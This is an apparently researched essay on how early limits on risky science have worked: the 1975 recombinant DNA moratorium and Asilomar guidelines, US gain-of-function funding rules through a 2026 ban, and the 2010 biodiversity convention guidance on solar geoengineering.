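The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested the moratorium but all of them observed it. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work, and several of the people with the most to lose, including Cohen and Boyer, had signed the letter. Another signatory, David Baltimore, put aside his polio experiments. The pause also covered a small part of biology and would probably be short, and it ended after seven months.

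Some scientists thought even mild precautions would take too many resources. At an earlier meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that safety measures would take money and time from cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk", as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

### Matching containment to a guess

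About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. They spent most of the meeting arguing about which experiments were dangerous, and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained that nobody could measure the risks. He had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. On the last evening, several lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if an accident hurt someone. The organisers stayed up late drafting a statement, and nearly everyone accepted it the next morning. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

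In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They had almost no data, so they based their estimates on where the DNA came from. For example, they thought DNA from mammals and birds was more dangerous than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

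| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting frog or insect DNA into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air flowing inwards, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
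| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The statement also put off experiments that were feasible but, in the organisers' view, too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These would have used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or large cultures of bacteria making harmful products. Berg and colleagues called all their assignments provisional and expected to revise them up or down.

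The main new idea was to use weakened bacteria. Air locks and gloves fail if someone makes a mistake, but a bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in the laboratory should die if it escapes. The participants thought such strains could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and agreed to share them freely.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar statement into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference, and the NIH issued the rules as guidelines in June 1976. They set out four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3), and specified the combination required for each kind of experiment. Forty-nine biologists signed a letter in August 1975 complaining that a draft was weaker than what had been agreed at Asilomar,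 and the committee tightened the draft, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

Any institution that took NIH money for this research had to follow the guidelines, and most people needed that money to do the work. The NIH enforced the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission, and he lost some of his research funding as a result. Private companies did not have to comply, but generally did.

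### How the rules came down

In June 1977 experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. The strain came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. British microbiologists had already asked volunteers to swallow K-12 and found that it disappeared from their guts within days. Talbot, an NIH official, reports that the participants at Falmouth agreed that K-12 was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Peterson's chronology gives a narrower conclusion, that the altered strain could infect people but could not start an epidemic. Even the narrower conclusion removed the worst fears of 1971. By that October Berg no longer thought the evidence supported his original concern.

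The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Virologists at the NIH wanted to find out whether bacteria carrying the virus's DNA could infect a mouse, which was close to what Pollack had feared for people. They first had to measure how well the DNA could infect an animal without the virus's protein coat. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a typical mouse, but mice that ate microgram quantities, at least about a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

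In companion experiments, the group put the complete viral DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Injecting purified recombinant DNA did infect mice if it contained two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end.

Critics of deregulation, including at least one member of the NIH's committee, thought these infections were evidence of danger. They also pointed out that weakened strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected, and that nobody had tested whether the strains passed genes to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. These were fair criticisms of the weakened strains, but they did not show that a strain that survived a little longer or passed on a gene would make anyone ill.

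In December 1978, three months before the polyoma results appeared in print, the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. So it was relying mainly on expert judgement about K-12 and on several years of work without an accident. That record was weak evidence that strict rules were unnecessary, because the work had been done under them. Better evidence came as the rules loosened. From January 1980 scientists could do most experiments at P1, the level of an ordinary hospital laboratory, and by 1983, when Talbot was writing, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

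### Was the caution worth the price?

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that the moratorium and the guidelines achieved their immediate aims. There was almost no danger to avert, so their main benefit was accidental. Chemists and physicists had been joining the field without learning how to handle microbes, and Asilomar forced them to learn. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count the improvement in laboratory safety among the conference's most important consequences.

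Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape from laboratories once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single outbreak would devastate civilisation. The Asilomar rules were a good response to moderate hazards, but nobody knows whether they would have contained an extreme one, especially as the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. It is also unclear whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their own field because of a suspicion.

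Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake, calling it "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for having signed the letter. The political reaction partly supported his view. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and members of Congress soon introduced 16 bills to regulate the field, with penalties that included prison. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, but scientists spent much time opposing them. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. When asked on television in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said it had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

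Defenders of the pause reply that scientists have to act on what they know. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who had served three terms on the NIH committee, argued this in his 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He said everyone knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could harm laboratory workers, but nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating what the new combinations would do. He thought Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. Grace adds that those who urged caution did not necessarily think harm was likely. She found no strong argument for safety that scientists in 1975 clearly should have recognised, and no evidence that they had come close to disaster.

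The moratorium, which lasted seven months and ended on schedule, is easier to defend than the guidelines of 1976. The guidelines were supposed to be easy to revise but contained no clear procedure for revising them. Walters thinks the lack of a procedure mattered more than their initial strictness, because a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. By early 1979 even Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm, was complaining that the rules were not being relaxed fast enough. A delay of two or three years is also substantial for a method that soon allowed bacteria to make human insulin.

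The precautions also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson wrote in his preface that the rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". In 1977 a resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to block the polyoma experiments, whose purpose was to measure the danger, until the NIH had studied their environmental impact. The court let the experiments go ahead the following year. The pause would probably have been shorter if it had exempted and funded such tests from the start.

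### What the scientists left out

Other critics think the scientists worried about too few things. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, although one working group did warn about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. Sheldon Krimsky, in his history of the controversy, quoted by Grace, objects that the participants assessed the experiments they wanted to do and did not consider commercial uses or misuse. Mertz, by contrast, had worried about eugenics as well as cancer.

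Recombinant DNA was already close to commercial use. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi shows that Berg knew about it. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology safely. Yi doubts that anyone controlled it effectively in the race that followed, in which researchers in San Francisco broke the rules while cloning the insulin gene.

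In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which may secure their autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, made a similar point in 1975 when he told the scientists that weighing the risks against the benefits was "a social decision".

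The reaction in Cambridge and Congress fits Hurlbut's account, but any announcement that scientists were worried about making new diseases might have caused the same reaction. Berg believed that the scientists' openness had earned them public trust, which they would not have had if outsiders had raised the alarm. Neither his claim nor Hurlbut's is easy to test.

Cambridge appointed a review board of outsiders, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Many scientists had feared that the public would stop their work. The board's decision suggests they could have shared control earlier without losing much.

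A narrow agenda did help the scientists reach agreement in 1975. In February 2025, more than 300 people, including artists, ethicists and regulators, returned to Asilomar for an anniversary meeting with a broader agenda that covered weapons, AI in biology and the release of engineered organisms. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the discussions on releasing organisms produced few clear regulatory lines and that some participants were frustrated. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told the meeting that people remember 1975 as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to avoid regulation. There is evidence for each view, since compliance with the pause was remarkable, the feared germs did not exist, and one of the scientists' aims was to avoid outside control.

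### A danger that was already within reach

Grace concluded that Asilomar differs most from work on AI risk in its timing. She found no sign that anyone at the conference was preparing for a danger fifteen years away. Baltimore told her that they spent little time on anything more than five years off because they were busy with what was already possible.

The biologists' task was easier because the technique that worried them already existed. Few people had to agree, and the organisers could list the experiments that worried them because others were already asking for the materials. Biologists could also build something close to the organism they feared and test it in mice, which they did within five years of the moratorium. Someone who worried about genetic engineering in 1955 could not have done any of this, because nobody yet knew how to cut and join genes.

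## Why did limits on gain-of-function research arrive after the experiments?

By the mid-2000s virologists could alter influenza viruses, and some were discussing whether anyone should make a more contagious one. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch recalled in Scientific American in 2015 that the conversation soon stalled and the research "steamed ahead". Two laboratories had made more contagious viruses by 2011. The US government did not restrict funding for this kind of work until 2014.

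*Gain-of-function research* alters an infectious agent so that it causes disease more readily, spreads more easily or infects new species, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Biologists also use the phrase for techniques that could never start an epidemic, so Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, prefer the narrower term *potential pandemic pathogen*, which means a new microbe that would probably both make people seriously ill and spread efficiently among them. Research that aims to create one is a tiny part of infectious disease research.

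### Two studies of bird flu

In the early 2000s the bird flu virus H5N1 killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Health officials feared it would evolve to spread more easily. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo separately looked for genetic changes that would let the virus spread among mammals, so that people monitoring wild strains could watch for them. By 2011 both teams had made viruses that spread more easily among ferrets, which they used as a stand-in for people.

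Fouchier announced that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". When the teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the director of the NIH, asked them to wait while it considered whether the details would help someone make a weapon. By then the viruses existed, so the board could influence only who learned how to make them. Both papers came out in 2012.

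The NIH could have raised the question much earlier, because it funded the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both studies to subcontracts under a single NIH award.

Early in 2012 an international group of influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments on H5N1 for 60 days. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months while scientists argued over whether and how to do the research. The pause was voluntary, like the moratorium that led to Asilomar, but Berg's committee had asked for that moratorium before anyone made the organisms it was worried about.

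The argument continued after the pause. In 2013, 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that they wanted to do similar work on another bird flu, H7N9. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) point out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international rules existed for deciding whether such work should go ahead.

Accidents led to the next change. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that its staff had moved anthrax bacteria out of secure laboratories, believing they were dead, and had sent out flu samples without knowing they contained a dangerous bird flu. In July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group warned that accidents with newly created pathogens raised "grave new concerns" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*). That October the government stopped new funding for projects it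 could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. About 18 NIH projects may have fit this description. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily while advisers assessed the risks and benefits.

### Once in a thousand years, or once in 33 billion?

Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. US laboratories that handled dangerous agents at the second-highest level of containment had reported four accidental infections in records covering 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. The true rate at that level was probably higher, because the 2,044 included laboratories at other levels. In models, one worker infected with a transmissible flu had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak.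 Multiplying that chance by the 0.2% infection rate gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. The expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the mildest such pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll better.)

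Fouchier replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same accident records and concluded that his own laboratory, with ten staff, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. That is about 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply. The table shows where the difference comes from.

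| Fouchier's assumption | Basis | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 person-years, and a staff of ten | US accident records | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent accidents | His assumption | 10 |
| Vaccination protects staff | Studies of ordinary flu vaccine | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs work after an exposure | Clinical studies | 5 |
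| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | His assumption, citing clinical studies | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 people to one or none | Laboratory policy | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | His assumption | 2 |

Only the first row uses the accident records, and they don't fully support its estimate. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infections below one in 2,044 laboratory-years, or one in 70,000 person-years. But if the true rate were three in 2,044 laboratory-years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Statisticians therefore usually treat a record of no events in *n* years as compatible with any rate up to 3/*n*. Here that is 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

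The other rows depend on how well the precautions work. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) call the factors of 10 for laboratory safety and 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimate from clinical data that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argue that Fouchier counted some protections twice, because many workers in the original accident records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment.

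Multiplying the factors also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several of them. In Fouchier's calculation, antiviral treatment and quarantine together reduce the risk by a factor of 500, yet both require someone to notice the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, they could reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. The CDC accidents were worse in this respect, because the dangerous material had left the secure laboratory and the people it might have infected lacked the special training and equipment.

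Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures have weaknesses too, several of which they listed themselves. A specialised laboratory like Fouchier's may be much safer than the average laboratory in the records. A virus that spreads among ferrets may spread poorly among people, or kill fewer than 1% of those it infects. Fouchier also pointed to a decade of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection.

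The US government later commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. The lower end is well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for a single laboratory, but still tens of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure would give for a dozen laboratories.

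The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range may well be too high for the best laboratories. Fouchier's figure is much harder to defend, because nobody can observe an accident rate of once in billions of years. His figure therefore depends on its assumptions, and the chance that one of them is badly wrong is far greater than the risk he calculated. The accident records could support a claim that such pandemics are rare, but not that the danger is negligible.

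### A benefit that is just as hard to measure

Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature. This is a reason to do the experiments only if they help people prevent or prepare for natural pandemics.

As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air among mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, these laboratories would add roughly 0.14 to 1.4 percentage points to the annual risk of a pandemic, which is about 3.3% from natural causes. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, the research would need to avert roughly 4% to 42% of the harm from natural pandemics to offset the added risk. At Fouchier's much lower rate, almost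 any benefit would be enough.

Supporters of the research hoped that the genetic changes found in the ferret experiments would show which wild viruses to worry about. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after such changes turned up in viruses there. But nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so it is unknown whether watching for these changes identifies the right viruses. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs. The same genetic change can also have different effects in different strains.

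Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier's defence of his laboratory's safety undercut his case for the research. If viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, the experiments are safer, but they also reveal less about which viruses threaten people. If a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still high. Health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

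By this argument, critics also cannot treat ferret results as a reliable guide to human danger and then dismiss them as useless for surveillance. But the critics' case requires less accuracy from those results, because one dangerous strain is enough to cause a disaster, while surveillance needs predictions that are right fairly often.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that supporters should have compared the experiments with other uses of the money, such as other flu research, vaccines or surveillance, which might bring unexpected discoveries too. The experiments would have to do more good than those alternatives.

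### Review by the funder

In 2017 the government let funding resume under a new framework. A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments before the department paid for them. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged, according to Britschgi's 2025 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

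The small number of reviews could mean that dangerous projects were rare, or that the NIH rarely referred them. The NIH, which belongs to the same department as the panel, chose which proposals to send it. An agency has little reason to classify a proposal as a possible cause of a pandemic when it wants the field to advance and its staff have already judged the proposal worth funding.

The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, perhaps after scientists altered it, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Before the pandemic, the United States helped pay for studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Britschgi, who thinks this type of research probably caused the pandemic, complains that the NIH kept funding the work during the 2014 pause and that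 the panel never vetted it afterwards. NIH officials have denied that the work was gain-of-function research under the rules of the time.

The dispute changed policy even though it had not been settled. According to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the pandemic and concern about the Wuhan studies prompted the rules that the White House issued in May 2024. SARS had escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, so there was already good evidence that laboratories can leak. But those outbreaks were small and did not produce a comparable political reaction.

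The 2024 policy combined the rules on pandemic pathogens with those on research that others could misuse, and it required special review for more studies. It was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, and funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the strictest review. The policy never took full effect. Institutions were due to start following it on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains.

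The deadline of 2 September 2025 passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

In the meantime the NIH tried to apply the order's own definition, and in July 2025 it suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Very few involved viruses. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a longtime critic of this research, accused the NIH's virology staff of failing to report the projects they oversaw. The order's vague wording may also have contributed. Either way, the suspension mostly missed the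 kind of work that had caused the alarm in 2011.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces special review with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To fall under the ban, an experiment must meet two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes are:

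- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or more transmissible
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Earlier rules relied on lists of particular pathogens, whereas this definition can apply to any pathogen. If an experiment only might produce one of the outcomes, a new independent review body must confirm that the ban doesn't cover it before an agency can fund it.

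The policy applies to federal agencies, scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science money, and institutions that receive it. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals certified as posing no danger. A scientist whose work unexpectedly crosses the policy's risk threshold must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

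The independent body partly addresses the complaint that funders oversee themselves. But the funding agencies set it up, and it sees mainly what scientists, institutions and those agencies send it. Britschgi reports that full independence from the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

ASPR's web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as a single, clear standard. Many scientists disagree, including some who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch said the ways of implementing the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

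The policy's text supports his worry. The policy is based on the claim that some research is too dangerous whatever its benefits, but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. Two reviewers could therefore look at the same experiment and disagree about whether the ban applies.

Specialists in infectious disease mostly object that the ban will leave the country less prepared. The American Society for Microbiology said that stopping such broadly defined research would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*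 (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One possible answer is that few projects were reviewed after 2017. The objection to the broad wording is stronger, because a loose definition had already led to the suspension of tuberculosis projects.

Federal money is a *chokepoint*, meaning a funder, journal, material or supplier that most people need in order to build a technology. It is a strong one for American universities, because any institution that takes federal life-science money must also check its privately funded work and report dangerous projects every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop private work. The government can refuse to fund research in countries it distrusts, but those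 countries can still pay for it themselves. Around the time of the H7N9 letters, a Chinese team made hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus, work that Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, called "appallingly irresponsible".

The policy also restricts making dangerous organisms but mostly not designing them. Scientists may use computer models, including AI, to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but that the policy does not forbid the use of AI in hazardous projects.

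In one case the limit came first. The policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Some scientists fear that such microbes could threaten all natural life. Nobody has made one yet, whereas laboratories were already altering flu viruses when the rules on that work arrived.

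## What have early limits on solar geoengineering achieved?

In October 2010, the governments belonging to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted guidance against engineering the climate until scientists understood the consequences. As with mirror organisms, the limit came before the capability, and nobody can engineer the climate on a large scale even now. Sixteen years later, there is a record of who has followed the guidance and who has not.

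### Copying a volcano

*Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. In the best-studied method, *stratospheric aerosol injection*, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, a layer of air that starts about 10 kilometres up. Rain soon washes particles out of the lower air, but in the stratosphere they last one to three years.

Such particles have already cooled the planet after volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which turned into droplets of sulphuric acid. These cooled the planet by up to 0.5°C for about a year and a half, according to *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Erbach, 2026). Climate models suggest that injecting roughly the same amount every year would cool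 the Earth by up to 1°C.

Pinatubo is a poor guide to what decades of injections would do, because it was a single pulse that faded before the oceans had fully responded. With continuous injection, new particles might also stick to old ones, forming larger particles that fall sooner and reflect less light for their weight.

Solar geoengineering also faces practical obstacles. Erbach reports that the special aircraft needed would take around a decade to develop, and that engineers still need a way to produce particles of a uniform size. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a non-profit that promotes this research, sets out three phases of work on sulphur particles before any monitored cooling could begin. Done one after another, the phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion.

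### Four fears

The first fear concerns regional side effects. Reflecting sunlight can offset the average warming from greenhouse gases, but it does not restore the old climate. Rainfall would probably decrease overall, but unevenly, and a shift in the monsoons could ruin harvests. Models disagree about the regional pattern. Weather also varies so much naturally that scientists might be unable to tell whether the injections had caused a particular drought.

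This uncertainty makes it more dangerous for one country to act alone. A neighbour suffering a drought might blame the injections, rightly or wrongly, and retaliate. Small states and rich individuals are less of a worry, since Erbach puts the cost of one degree of cooling at tens of billions of dollars a year. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. In *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026), the security analyst Erin Sikorsky says the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". It is harder to see who would stop either country from acting alone.

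A third fear is *termination shock*, the rapid warming that would follow if injections stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases remained high. Erbach expects the masked warming to return over one to two decades. If the injections had been masking 1°C, this would add 0.5°C to 1°C of warming per decade, compared with a current rate of about 0.35°C. Even with ambitious emission cuts, the injections might have to continue for around a century. Supporters answer that operators could reduce the dose gradually. That would work for a planned ending, but a war or an economic collapse might leave no one able to manage the reduction.

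People may make less effort to cut emissions if they expect a technical remedy, but the evidence for this is thin. In one experiment with almost 2,300 participants, information about solar geoengineering did not change their behaviour or their stated views on climate policy. However, the experiment did not test governments and oil companies, which are the more serious worry because they have more to gain from delay.

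### The 2010 decision

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text of a request that governments prevent any geoengineering that could affect biodiversity until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and people have properly considered the environmental, social and economic risks. The request exempts small scientific studies "in a controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and have already assessed the possible environmental effects.

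In the decision's opening words, the parties only invited governments "to consider the guidance", according to their national circumstances. That is much weaker than a moratorium (a stop to some activity until stated conditions are met), which is what supporters often call the decision. *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an article from the solar geoengineering information site SRM360, concludes that no country has adopted the prohibition and that calling the decision a de facto moratorium is misleading. When the convention's secretariat asked governments what they had done in response, very few answered, as the parties acknowledged in a 2016 decision published by InforMEA. The United States never ratified the convention.

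The conditions for lifting the restriction are also vague. Berg's committee had asked for a pause until a meeting early the following year, but the 2010 decision sets no end date and does not say who would judge whether the science was adequate. Lifting the restriction also depends partly on a global system of control that does not exist. In 2012 the parties to the biodiversity convention noted that there was no common understanding of where such a system should be placed. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree to set up an expert group, and in November of that year the parties to the convention reaffirmed the 2010 decision.

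### Two cancelled experiments and some unauthorised balloons

The decision allowed small experiments, but the best-known ones did not go ahead anyway.

SPICE, a British university project, planned in 2011 to pump water up a hose to a balloon tethered a kilometre above a disused airfield. The engineers wanted to learn how a much longer hose might behave. The water could not have affected the climate, but campaigners objected and the funders postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The project's laboratory work and modelling continued.

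SCoPEx, a Harvard University experiment, was designed to release up to a couple of kilograms of material, such as calcium carbonate, from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure what happened to it. The team planned a first flight over Arctic Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected. The project's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted the public, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Another planned outdoor experiment, in California, also ended amid public opposition.

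Neither SPICE nor the Swedish test flight threatened biodiversity, so the 2010 decision gave no clear reason to stop them. Local opponents, advisory committees and funders stopped them instead. SRM360 describes the decision's consequences as mainly political, because it encouraged some groups to push for restrictions.

In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American company, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Baja California without asking for anyone's approval. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to pay for more releases. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate. Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023, but it is unclear whether the ban ever became law. The company obtained a US patent in December 2025. A year later it had about 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*.

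American states have since passed stricter rules, with four banning solar geoengineering experiments by May 2026 and 14 more considering bans. SRM360 traces the wording of these bills to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals on the public. Banning spraying that is not happening has little immediate effect, but the bans would also stop a university from releasing a few kilograms of chalk in an experiment.

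### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is a more serious venture than Make Sunsets. Two former Israeli government physicists and a physics professor founded it in 2023 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spray and monitor them. It raised $60 million in October 2025, bringing its total to $75 million. According to *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, a news report on the deal, the company was either creating a new way to do this research or violating the field's informal norms. Stardust required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying its technology.

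In April 2026 the company published its own rules. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for any system of this kind. The materials should be safe for people and the environment, operators should be able to raise or lower the dose, and monitoring should be precise. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a separate set of principles would serve as the company's voluntary code of conduct.

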